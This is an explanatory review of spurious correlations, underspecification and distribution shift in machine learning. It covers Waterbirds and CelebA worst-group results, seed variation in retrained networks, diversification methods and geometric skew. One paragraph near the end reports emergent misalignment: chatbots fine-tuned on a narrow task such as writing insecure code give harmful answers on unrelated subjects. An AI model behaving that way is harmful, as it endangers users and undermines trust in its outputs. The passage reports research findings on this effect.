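# Spurious correlations and underspecification in overparameterised models, and whether hand-designed features protect against distribution shift

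## What is a spurious correlation, and when does it do harm?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a property of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but not in every setting where people want to use the model. A model that relies on the association can pass its tests and then fail under distribution shift, when the data it is used on differ from the data it was trained on.

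Much of the research uses Waterbirds, a set of doctored photographs in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it from an existing collection of bird photographs, each with a species label and an outline of the bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbirds", and all other species "landbirds". They then cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a new background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training pictures, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and gave the rest the opposite background.

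Two properties of each picture therefore predict the label. The bird is a core feature, because it determines the label in every setting of interest. The background is a spurious feature, because it is correlated with the label in training but may not be elsewhere. Examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious feature form a group, so Waterbirds has four groups.

The same researchers set up a second task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, in which the label is hair colour (blond or not) and the spurious feature is gender. The imbalance was already in the collection, with no pasting involved. The source paper gives the total size of each dataset and the size of its smallest group. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the full counts, and *ExMap* (2024) reports matching counts for the Waterbirds training set.

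| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
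| CelebA | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

### What the average hides

If a classifier uses only the background and answers "waterbird" whenever there is water, it is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures, an average accuracy of 95.0%. It is wrong on every landbird over water and every waterbird over land, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The average stays high because those two groups contain only 240 pictures in total.

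For this reason researchers report a second number. The worst-group error of a model $w$ is the highest error rate that it has on any group $g$:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{wg}(w) = \max_{g}\ \mathrm{Err}_g(w)$$

For the background-only classifier it is 100%. Worst-group accuracy is the same quantity turned round, 100% minus the worst-group error.

In CelebA, gender is a good predictor of hair colour only for men. About 24% of the women are blond, while 98% of the men are not blond. A classifier that answers "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man is therefore right on only 55.1% of the training pictures, which is worse than answering "not blond" for everybody (85.1%). A more accurate shortcut is to answer "not blond" for every man and use the hair only for women. If such a classifier judged women's hair perfectly, it would reach 99.1% average accuracy while misclassifying every blond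 man.

Real networks do not go that far, but they go some of the way. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the label:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Every example counts equally in training, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry about 1% of the weight. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, this way after it had already been trained on other images. On new Waterbirds pictures, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, it was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The same pattern appeared in a text task, where a network had to decide whether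 one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are associated with contradiction in the training data, and the network's accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

All of these networks fit the rare training examples, with at least 99.9% accuracy on the worst training group in all three tasks. The Waterbirds network correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land but misclassified four in ten new ones. A network that used only the background would have misclassified all the new ones, so this network must also have used other features.

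The Waterbirds test set is balanced, with half of each kind of bird on each background, so the background-only classifier would get exactly half of it right. To keep average accuracy comparable with training, the researchers weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set. CelebA's test set keeps its natural imbalance and has only 180 blond men, so the worst-group accuracy is noisy. In one comparison, the researchers report a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points for it, against 0.2 for the average.

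The starting point of training also matters. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained ordinary networks from scratch, without first training them on other images. Accuracy was 88.8% on data like the training data and 32.2% on the worst group for Waterbirds, and 92.4% and 50.5% for CelebA. The worst-group result is lower than the 2019 network's on one dataset and higher on the other, and the two papers chose their final models by different criteria, so neither paper's numbers are fixed properties of the datasets. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy appears in both papers.

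### What makes a correlation spurious

Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for a correlation without causation that arises by chance or because a third variable drives both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but a model that predicted tides from brightness might keep working reasonably well.

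Machine-learning researchers rarely use the causal definition. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that framed spurious correlations causally. The most common criterion, used in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. The others were that it is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it is socially or ethically harmful (80) and that a person would not use it (53). Some papers used more than one criterion. The definition at the start of this section uses the generalisation criterion.

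Bell and Wang complain that papers in that majority seldom name the data to which a correlation ought to generalise. No correlation survives every possible change, so whether one counts as spurious depends on which settings are chosen. Waterbirds rests on a decision that background is irrelevant to what a bird is. That seems right for naming the species in a picture, but it would be odd for guessing which birds live around a given lake, because gulls do keep to water.

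*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in nature, such as between a bird and its habitat, from those introduced by data collection, such as a signature that happens to appear in one class of picture. It also distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which is a model's use of that correlation. A dataset can therefore contain many spurious correlations that a given model ignores.

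A well-known shortcut in medical imaging came from how the data was collected. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the image, and its position differs slightly between hospitals. The networks detected the token, which indicated the hospital and therefore something about how common pneumonia was there.

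Using such a cue can help a model on pictures like those it was trained on. In Waterbirds, the background is right 95% of the time, even when the bird is small or half hidden. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in regression with many input variables, there is a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss, so some reliance can improve performance on data like the training data. Relying on the cue does harm when the proportions change, or when accuracy on the rare group matters in itself. If the share of birds on the "wrong" background rises from 5% to 50%, the background-only classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, a drop that nobody could have predicted from its earlier average accuracy.

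### Many ways to fit the same data

The networks above classified almost every training picture correctly. A model with more than enough parameters to reach zero training error is overparameterised, and more than one solution can reach zero training error. On Waterbirds, a network could do so by recognising birds, or by using the background and memorising the 240 exceptions. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method arrive at one such solution rather than another that fits equally well.

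Minimising average loss does not determine which features a model uses. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier that could rely on the body of the car or on the highway behind it, and points out that nothing in plain training stops it from using the highway alone. In Waterbirds-100%, a harsher version of the bird dataset, every training bird appears on its usual background (*AIM*, 2025), so no training picture can distinguish a model that classifies by the bird from one that classifies by the background. Researchers use the term underspecification when the training and validation data leave open which of many equally accurate models training will produce.

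Linear classifiers have an inductive bias that mathematicians understand exactly. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the products and takes the label from the sign of the sum. If many of them separate the training classes without error, the maximum-margin classifier is the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training point. It is also called the minimum-norm classifier, because with labels $y_i$ of +1 and −1 it comes from the shortest weight vector $w$ that satisfies

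$$y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \quad \text{for every training example } i,$$

and the distance from the boundary to the nearest point is then $1/\lVert w \rVert$.

Gradient descent, the usual method of training by small steps that reduce the loss, approaches this classifier when it minimises the standard logistic loss on separable data, even if nobody specifies that classifier as the goal. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) use this fact to explain why larger models did worse on the worst group in some of their experiments.

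### Two kinds of shift

Waterbirds changes the proportions of groups that were all present in training. A new hospital is another sort of change. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, describe both with one formula. Suppose the data come from several domains $d$, such as hospitals, cameras or regions, each with its own distribution $P_d$. The training data and the data in use are then two mixtures:

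$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

In a subpopulation shift, every domain in the test data also occurs in training, and only the weights $q_d$ differ. Waterbirds is an example if each group counts as a domain, and *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses it as a test case for this kind of shift. Landbirds make up 77% of the training pictures and 78% of the test pictures, so the change is almost entirely in how birds are paired with backgrounds. Waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% of the training pictures to 11.1% of the test pictures.

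Under this kind of shift, worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on average accuracy, because the average on any new mixture is a weighted mean of the group accuracies. The ERM network with 60.0% accuracy on its worst Waterbirds group should therefore score at least about 60% on any mixture of the four groups, provided the kinds of pictures within each group don't change.

That guarantee does not hold in the second case, domain generalisation, where the test domains do not occur in training. The new $P_d$ could differ in a way that none of the old ones did, so no list of training groups bounds the loss in advance. Koh and colleagues, who use this term, give a medical example called Camelyon17, a set of small image patches from lymph node slides, labelled by whether they contain tumour. The slides come from five hospitals, and those from the test hospital are not used in training. Earlier work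 on similar data suggests that most of the variation between hospitals comes from how laboratories stain the tissue. In experiments by Li and colleagues, ordinary networks scored 95.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 78.3% on patches from the unseen one.

Some problems mix the two. In FMoW, a collection of satellite images, the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. Both sets cover the same regions of the world, but Africa has far fewer images than the Americas. A domain can also appear so rarely in training that either description would fit.

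A new domain does not always reduce performance. Koh and colleagues included a dataset in their benchmark only if the shift substantially reduced performance, and the datasets they list as not qualifying include object recognition for driving in new locations and rating prediction for Yelp reviews by new users. They also warn that robustness to one shift may not carry over to another. Success on Waterbirds is evidence that a remedy handles changed proportions, but whether it also works in a new hospital has to be tested separately.

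### Features that people design

In the image examples so far, the network receives raw pixels and learns during training which quantities to compute from them. These internal quantities are called learned features. A hand-designed feature is an input computed with a formula that people chose in advance, based on their knowledge of the subject.

A phone's accelerometer records acceleration many times a second, and the standard deviation of those readings over a few seconds is a simple hand-designed feature. It is close to zero for someone sitting still and large for someone running. An example from images is $4\pi A / P^2$, where $A$ and $P$ are the area and perimeter of a cell nucleus outlined on a tissue slide. It is 1 for a perfect circle and smaller for a more ragged shape.

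Developers once wrote by hand many of the formulas that define a model's features. According to Bell and Wang, this was slow and prone to error, but it forced people to state which aspects of the data they considered relevant. Automatic feature learning replaced this work, and the features a network finds useful are not always ones an engineer would have picked.

Hand-designed features are attractive under distribution shift because they can exclude properties that vary between settings. A formula for the roundness of a nucleus, for example, does not use the colour of the stain. But the software that traces the outline of the nucleus may itself depend on the stain, and a formula that ignores the stain may discard useful evidence. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether features that people design or choose make a model more reliable when the hospital, the phone or the population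 changes. They should compare models with and without such features under the same shift.

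## Why can models with equal test scores behave differently after deployment?

A team can train the same network twice on the same data, changing only the random numbers that set its starting weights, and get two models that score the same on an ordinary test but differently on data from a new source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to underspecification. It makes two kinds of model harder to compare under distribution shift, because a kind of model often has no fixed level of performance there.

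They look at the whole training pipeline: the network design, the training data, the training procedure and a final check on held-out examples drawn like the training data. Let $R_P(f)$ be the average loss of a predictor $f$ on new data from the training distribution $P$. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors whose loss is close to the lowest achievable, that is, many members of the set

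$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : R_P(f) \le \min_{f'} R_P(f') + \varepsilon \,\}$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. The held-out score cannot separate the members of this set. That would be harmless if they all behaved alike in use, but their losses on the deployment data may differ widely. How well the product works then depends on something that nobody chose for that purpose, such as the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator.

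### An epidemic with two unknowns

One of the paper's examples involves no neural network at all. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$), and describes how the numbers change over time:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{I}{N}S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{I}{N}S - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}$$

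Here $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and $D$ is the average time they stay infectious. The forecaster has to estimate both from the early infection counts.

Early on, almost everybody is still susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the middle equation becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

Infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the early counts determine only that difference. If it is 0.1 per day, the counts fit both a disease with $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$ days and one with $\beta = 0.15$ and $D = 20$ days.

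The two forecasts diverge once susceptible people start to run out. In this model, the share of the population infected at the peak is $1 - (1 + \ln \beta D)/(\beta D)$, which is 1.5% for the first pair and 30% for the second. In a city of a million, that is about 15,000 people compared with 300,000.

In a simulation, D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of $\beta$ and $D$ that fitted the observed case counts identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. They fitted the parameters by gradient descent, and the starting value of $D$ determined which pair they got. The model they fitted was the one that had generated the data, so errors in its equations could not explain the difference. Epidemiologists get round this problem by using data other than case counts. Studies of how long patients carry the virus narrow down $D$, and surveys of social contact narrow down $\beta$.

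Something similar can happen in a network with more weights than training examples. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network whose first layer is random and only the second is trainable. Two such networks with different random first layers have the same error on ordinary data, but for either one, some small shift in the inputs roughly triples its error while hardly affecting the other's. The researchers designed that shift against one particular network, so the result proves that such shifts exist but not how often real shifts resemble them.

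The third example uses ordinary linear models on real genetic data. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model that predicts a trait can use any one variant from a cluster to represent the rest. The researchers used mostly British records to build 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of representatives. All the models did about equally well on new British records, but their results on a "non-British" group varied far more. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A standard tool for choosing representatives did slightly better than random choice on the British data and no better on the other group.

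### Retraining the same model

The researchers looked for the same thing in practical systems by retraining several deep networks many times with small, arbitrary changes. They confirmed that the copies scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, then gave them stress tests, which probe behaviour the ordinary test does not cover.

| Task | Models | What differed | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
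| Objects in photographs (ResNet-50) | 50 | Random seed | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 19.7% ± 2.4 on pixelated images |
| Objects in photographs (BiT) | 30 | Fine-tuning seed and type of starting weights | 86.2% ± 0.1 | 46.2% ± 1.9 on images with altered contrast |
| Eye disease in retinal images | 10 | Starting weights at fine-tuning | Small spread | Larger spread on an unseen camera type |
| Skin conditions | 10 | Starting weights at fine-tuning | Small spread | Larger spread within some skin types |
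| Sentence similarity (BERT) | 100 | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | 0.87 to 0.90 | Gender correlation 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Pronoun resolution (BERT) | 100 | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | 96.0% to 96.5% | Gender correlation 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Kidney injury from health records | 15 | Seed and type of recurrent unit | 34.6 to 36.6 | Lower and more dispersed |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across models. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation on pixelated images is more than twenty times that on clean ones. Other changes produced less variation, with standard deviations of 0.3 points on brightened images and 0.2 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Pretraining the BiT network on 300 million extra images did not remove the effect.

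The medical evidence is weaker. For the retinal models, the spread on the unseen camera was larger than sampling noise in its 287 test images would explain (p = 0.007). Two models that differed only in seed also had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted risk and actual frequency) on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. For the skin models, sampling noise could explain the spread in three of the four skin types examined. For the fourth, p was 0.03, which is weak evidence across four tests, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

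The text experiments used BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. It was trained five times from scratch, and each copy was fine-tuned 20 times per task. The similarity task tested, for many professions, whether a model scored a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The difference between the two scores was then correlated with the actual percentage of women in each profession. A high correlation means that the model relies on gender. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, although their accuracy was nearly the same. Accuracy did not reliably predict how much a model relied on gender, with a rank correlation of 0.21 on this task and 0.08 on the pronoun task. A model could therefore do these tasks well without a strong gender shortcut, but the training pipeline only sometimes produced such a model.

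The pretraining seed mattered too, especially for pronouns, where models fine-tuned from the same copy of BERT tended to give similar results. On another test, which measured stereotypes, the five copies differed by 3.35 points. That was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training data. A ranking based on one run of each model could therefore reflect the seeds as much as the designs.

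Ordinary test scores can partly predict accuracy on some kinds of shifted data. The same BERT copies also learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with ordinary test accuracies between 83.4% and 84.4%. These accuracies correlated moderately with accuracy on misspelled sentences (rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.43), but hardly at all with accuracy on a test in which words shared by the two sentences are misleading (0.07).

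In the kidney example, the unwanted cue is hospital routine. Staff take most blood samples in the morning and order extra ones for patients who worry them, so the timing of a test is correlated with risk in a way that may not hold in another hospital. The researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes reduced performance by different amounts in different models. Two networks that differed only in random seed each changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients and times.

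### Structural failure and underspecified failure

Other failures under shift occur because the spurious feature really does improve the score on data like the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call these structural failures. Their example is a skin-cancer network, studied by Winkler and colleagues in 2019, that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. The surgeon may have known things about the patient that the photograph does not show. If so, the ink carries information that the mole's appearance does not, and the best possible predictor on the training distribution has to use it. That information is missing when a clinic uses the network before a surgeon has examined the patient, because no one has marked the mole yet.

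In an underspecified failure, a model that used only the core feature would score as well as any other, but the data contain too few cases in which the core and spurious features point to different answers, so training may settle on either. Waterbirds-100%, where every training bird is on its usual background, is a clear example if the birds are visible enough to recognise. The ordinary Waterbirds has elements of both kinds of failure, since the 240 training birds on the unusual background count against relying on the background, but the background also helps identify birds that are half hidden.

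Structural failures and underspecification need different remedies. Retraining with another seed does not fix a structural failure, because the wrong model scores better on the objective. Developers have to change the objective or the data, for instance by collecting examples from several hospitals and looking for relationships that hold in all of them, and they should expect to lose some accuracy on the original distribution. In the underspecified case, they need an extra requirement that picks a good model out of $\mathcal{F}^*$. Since all the models in $\mathcal{F}^*$ score about the same, this requirement need not lower accuracy on the ordinary test. For example, the kidney model predicted just as well on ordinary data after the researchers removed the time stamps from its input. Averaging the predictions of models trained with many seeds is a weaker remedy, because the average includes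 the models that fail.

Designers can also build an extra requirement into the network itself. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) gives a small example, comparing five pairs of networks, each pair with its own seeds, on a simulated robot-pushing task. In unfamiliar orientations, the angular error of the plain networks rose by between 4.5 and 15.2 degrees. The other network in each pair had rotational symmetry built in, and its error fell by 1.0 degrees on average and never rose by more than 0.3 degrees. This worked because the designers knew in advance that orientation should not matter. A hand-designed feature is another way to supply knowledge that the training data lack.

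Structural conflicts and underspecification are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. D'Amour and colleagues reason that a structural conflict should give identically trained models the same defects, while underspecification should make them differ. Variation between seeds is therefore good evidence of underspecification, but a lack of variation proves little. All 50 ResNet-50 models lost about 50 points on ObjectNet, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the choice of seed explains almost none of that loss. The cause might be a structural conflict, or an inductive bias in the training method so strong that it leads to the same poor solution every time. D'Amour and colleagues describe retraining with new seeds as a conservative test because it explores only a small part of $\mathcal{F}^*$.

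### Forcing models to use different features

A more thorough search trains several models together and penalises them for being alike. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, did this with input gradients. The gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ of a model at an input $x$ is the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output most. For each pair of models they added the penalty

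$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\ \nabla_x f_2(x)\big)$$

to the usual training loss. It is zero when the two gradients are at right angles, so that the small change with the most effect on one model has none on the other.

Each model could satisfy this penalty by relying on a few isolated pixels of its own. A second penalty therefore kept the gradients close to directions in which natural images vary, which were estimated from unlabelled pictures.

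They first tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, each picture predicts the label perfectly, so a model could use any of them and there is no structural conflict. In each of the four test sets, only one picture still matches the label. Eight networks trained in the ordinary way from different starting points all relied on the handwritten digit. When only one of the other pictures matched the label, even the best network scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The next section discusses this preference for simple features.

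With both penalties and a round of fine-tuning, the best of eight models reached 99.7% on digits, 90.9% on house numbers, 81.4% on clothing and 67.4% on vehicles. These scores are close to those of networks trained directly on each test condition.

The same researchers then used Camelyon17, the tumour images from five hospitals. They froze the internal features of a trained network and retrained only the final classifier. Ordinary retraining gave 68.4% accuracy on the unseen test hospital, with almost no variation between seeds. When they trained 12 classifiers under the two constraints, some scored above that level and others below it, and the best classifier in each run averaged 81.6%. The frozen features therefore already contained information that would have worked in the new hospital, but ordinary retraining had not used it. Comparing seeds alone would have suggested that 68.4% was the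 best accuracy these features allowed.

The researchers picked the best classifier using labelled images from the test hospital, which a developer would not normally have. Accuracy on the training hospitals could not guide the choice, because it had no correlation with accuracy on the test hospital. Labelled images from a different unseen hospital could not either, because the best classifier there was typically not the best at the test hospital. However, a small labelled sample from the test hospital was enough, since accuracy on 1% of its images, fewer than 1,000, correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on the rest.

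Picking the seed that scores best has the same problem. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies the share of inputs for which a small network's answer is mathematically proven not to change under slight disturbance. On handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. On images of frost on Mars, the correlation was weak, so the best seed on one test set could be mediocre on the other.

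DivDis and D-BAT, which other researchers proposed at about the same time, encourage models to differ in their answers instead of their gradients. Both methods train models to fit the same labelled data but disagree on a second, unlabelled dataset. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that their success depends heavily on the unlabelled data. D-BAT trains its second model to contradict the first on every unlabelled example, which works if the spurious feature is always misleading there. DivDis trains the two models' answers only to be statistically independent, which works if the spurious feature is misleading as often as it is correct. On pictures that paired a digit with a vehicle, each method did best under the condition that suited it, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points under other conditions. A developer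 who does not know what the spurious feature is can hardly know which condition applies.

Training more models does not solve the problem. A flexible network can label the unlabelled examples in any way, and with two classes and 1,000 examples there are $2^{1000}$ ways. Benoit and colleagues prove that for $n$ test examples there can be $2n - 1$ models, every two of which disagree on at least half the examples, with none right more than half the time. The methods do better in practice because networks favour some solutions over others, so the choice of network matters. On a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions to the spurious correlation and on a set of household objects, replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Going from two models to five did not close the gap; D-BAT's worst-group accuracy on this version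 of Waterbirds stayed at 57.1%. All these results assume that somebody picks the best model afterwards, so they are upper limits on the accuracy a user would get.

### Seed variation in recent pretrained models

Fewer people have repeated such experiments on models larger than BERT, which is small by current standards. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons over several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Recent measurements mostly use three to ten runs, and many don't include a test on shifted data.

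The closest successors to the BERT experiment study reward models, which are used to train chatbots by scoring their answers on how much people would like them. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary data. When two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. The disagreement tended to grow as chatbot training went on. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on the same data, on top of one frozen language model, Gemma-2B-IT. The variance of the ten scores for a single answer averaged more than 4, and constant offsets between the models did not explain it. Because the scale of these scores is arbitrary, we can't tell from the variance alone how often the ten models would prefer different answers.

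The spread in scores between seeds can be only moderately larger on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. *Sherpa* (2026), a paper on training a language model to teach another one, reports 72.2% ± 1.6 on familiar tasks and 64.4% ± 2.6 on unfamiliar ones across three seeds. The most variable single task, at ± 5.6, was a familiar one. None of these spreads is precise, because each comes from only three runs.

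Models for the same task can also differ in how much their performance depends on the random seed. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) for four pretrained chest X-ray models, each fine-tuned again with three new seeds. Two models' scores varied by 0.001 or less. A third, CheXWorld, had a standard deviation of 0.014 and averaged 0.579 across the new seeds, compared with 0.616 in its first run. *MVC-Bench* (2026) reports that the calibration of medical image-and-text models similarly depends on the underlying model.

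Underspecification, as D'Amour and colleagues define it, requires equal scores on the ordinary test, so a large seed effect does not always qualify. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances of 12 to 18 across five seeds on some standard language tests, or standard deviations of roughly 3.5 to 4.3 points. In these cases, a developer can use the ordinary test to identify and discard the weaker runs.

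Larger models may be more consistent across random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models that differed only in seed. After diverging early in training, larger models became more similar again, but smaller ones never did. Agreement remained worse on rare words. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covered 50 pretraining runs of models with up to 410 million parameters, found that training was highly consistent overall, with some outlier runs. Neither study measured accuracy under distribution shift.

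The task score may also not determine when training should stop. Fine-tuning a chatbot on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tracked this effect during the training of 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. It appeared late, after performance on the narrow task had nearly levelled off, so two versions of a model with almost the same task score could behave quite differently on other subjects. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule for one such fine-tuning and found no strong run that behaved better in general at a similar or lower training loss. Both findings can hold, because a model that stops training early has nearly finished learning the task but may still have a slightly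 higher loss. In that case, the training objective slightly favours the worse behaviour, so the failure is partly structural.

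## Why do networks learn the spurious feature when a better one is available?

Sometimes a model uses a spurious feature because the core feature doesn't provide enough information, as with the half-hidden birds in Waterbirds. But networks often rely on the spurious feature even in tasks where the core feature alone would classify every example correctly. They do so because of how the training examples are laid out and what gradient descent learns first.

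### Tasks that ought to be easy

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks that give a classifier no good reason to use the spurious feature. Their running example is telling cows from camels when most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand. They imposed five conditions, each of which rules out one known way for training to fail:

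1. The core feature determines the label in every domain. Otherwise the background could supply information that the animal's shape does not.
2. The core feature has the same distribution in every domain. Half-hidden camels at test time would lower accuracy whatever the model had learned about sand.
3. Among pictures with the same label, the core and spurious features are independent. Once you know that the animal is a camel, the background gives no further clue to its exact shape.
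4. The spurious feature takes only two values in training. This excludes cases where many weak spurious features add up to a nearly perfect one.
5. Each feature has its own input coordinates, so a linear classifier can give the spurious one zero weight without losing any core information.

In the smallest task that meets these conditions, the core feature $x$ equals the label $y$, which is +1 or −1. The spurious feature $s$ equals $y$ in a fraction $p$ of the training examples and $-y$ in the rest, so the data lie on the four corners of a square. For any $p$ below 1, the maximum-margin classifier separates the two classes using $x$ alone, so even a strong correlation does not make it use $s$.

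The result was different on real images. The researchers converted pictures of handwritten digits into 50,000 random features, added a two-valued spurious feature and fitted a maximum-margin classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then tested it on digits with the correlation fully reversed. The stronger the correlation had been in training, the lower the accuracy.

### Geometric skew

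All four corners of the square are equally far from the boundary, whereas real training sets contain both easy and hard examples. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the maximum-margin classifier's weight vector grew longer as the number of training images increased, both for digits and for small photographs. They take this growth as given, though they suspect it occurs because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples.

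The growth in the weight vector's length matters because the spurious feature agrees with the label in the majority of the training set and disagrees in the minority. With core features alone, fitting the minority takes a much shorter weight vector than fitting the whole set. The researchers call this gap geometric skew.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose that the hardest majority examples have a core value of only 0.25 in the direction of their label, while the hardest minority examples have a core value of 1. The spurious feature is still +1 or −1. A classifier computes $wx + vs$, and the maximum-margin one has the smallest $w^2 + v^2$ that satisfies

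$$0.25\,w + v \ge 1 \ \text{ (majority)}, \qquad w - v \ge 1 \ \text{ (minority)}.$$

If the model uses only the core feature, $v = 0$ and $w$ has to be 4, so the sum of squares is 16. The minimum sum that meets both conditions is 2.92, at $w = 1.6$ and $v = 0.6$. The spurious feature helps with the hard majority examples, and the minority examples are far enough from the boundary to stay on the correct side.

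This classifier makes no errors in training. But if a test example has a core value of 0.25 and the reversed spurious value, its score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier gets it wrong. It also misclassifies every other reversed example with a core value below 0.375.

Copying the easy minority examples a thousand times would not change this solution, because it depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. But adding one minority example with a core value of 0.25 would reduce $v$ to zero. The size of the spurious feature also matters. If it took the values ±0.1 instead of ±1, it would contribute only 0.14 to the score, and the reversed test example would be classified correctly.

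For tasks that meet all five conditions, with a spurious feature of ±1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on the spurious weight. In simplified form they are

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \ \le\ v \ \le\ \frac{1}{r} - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert w_{\min} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert},$$

where $w_{\text{all}}$ is the shortest core-only weight vector that fits the whole training set with a margin of 1, and $w_{\min}$ is the shortest that fits the minority. In the example $r$ is 0.25, so the bounds are 0 and 3, a wide range around the true 0.6. They are more informative at the extremes. As the minority disappears, $r$ falls towards 0 and the spurious weight rises to about 1 or more, enough to misclassify the hardest examples when the correlation reverses. As the groups become equally hard to fit, $r$ approaches 1 and the weight approaches 0.

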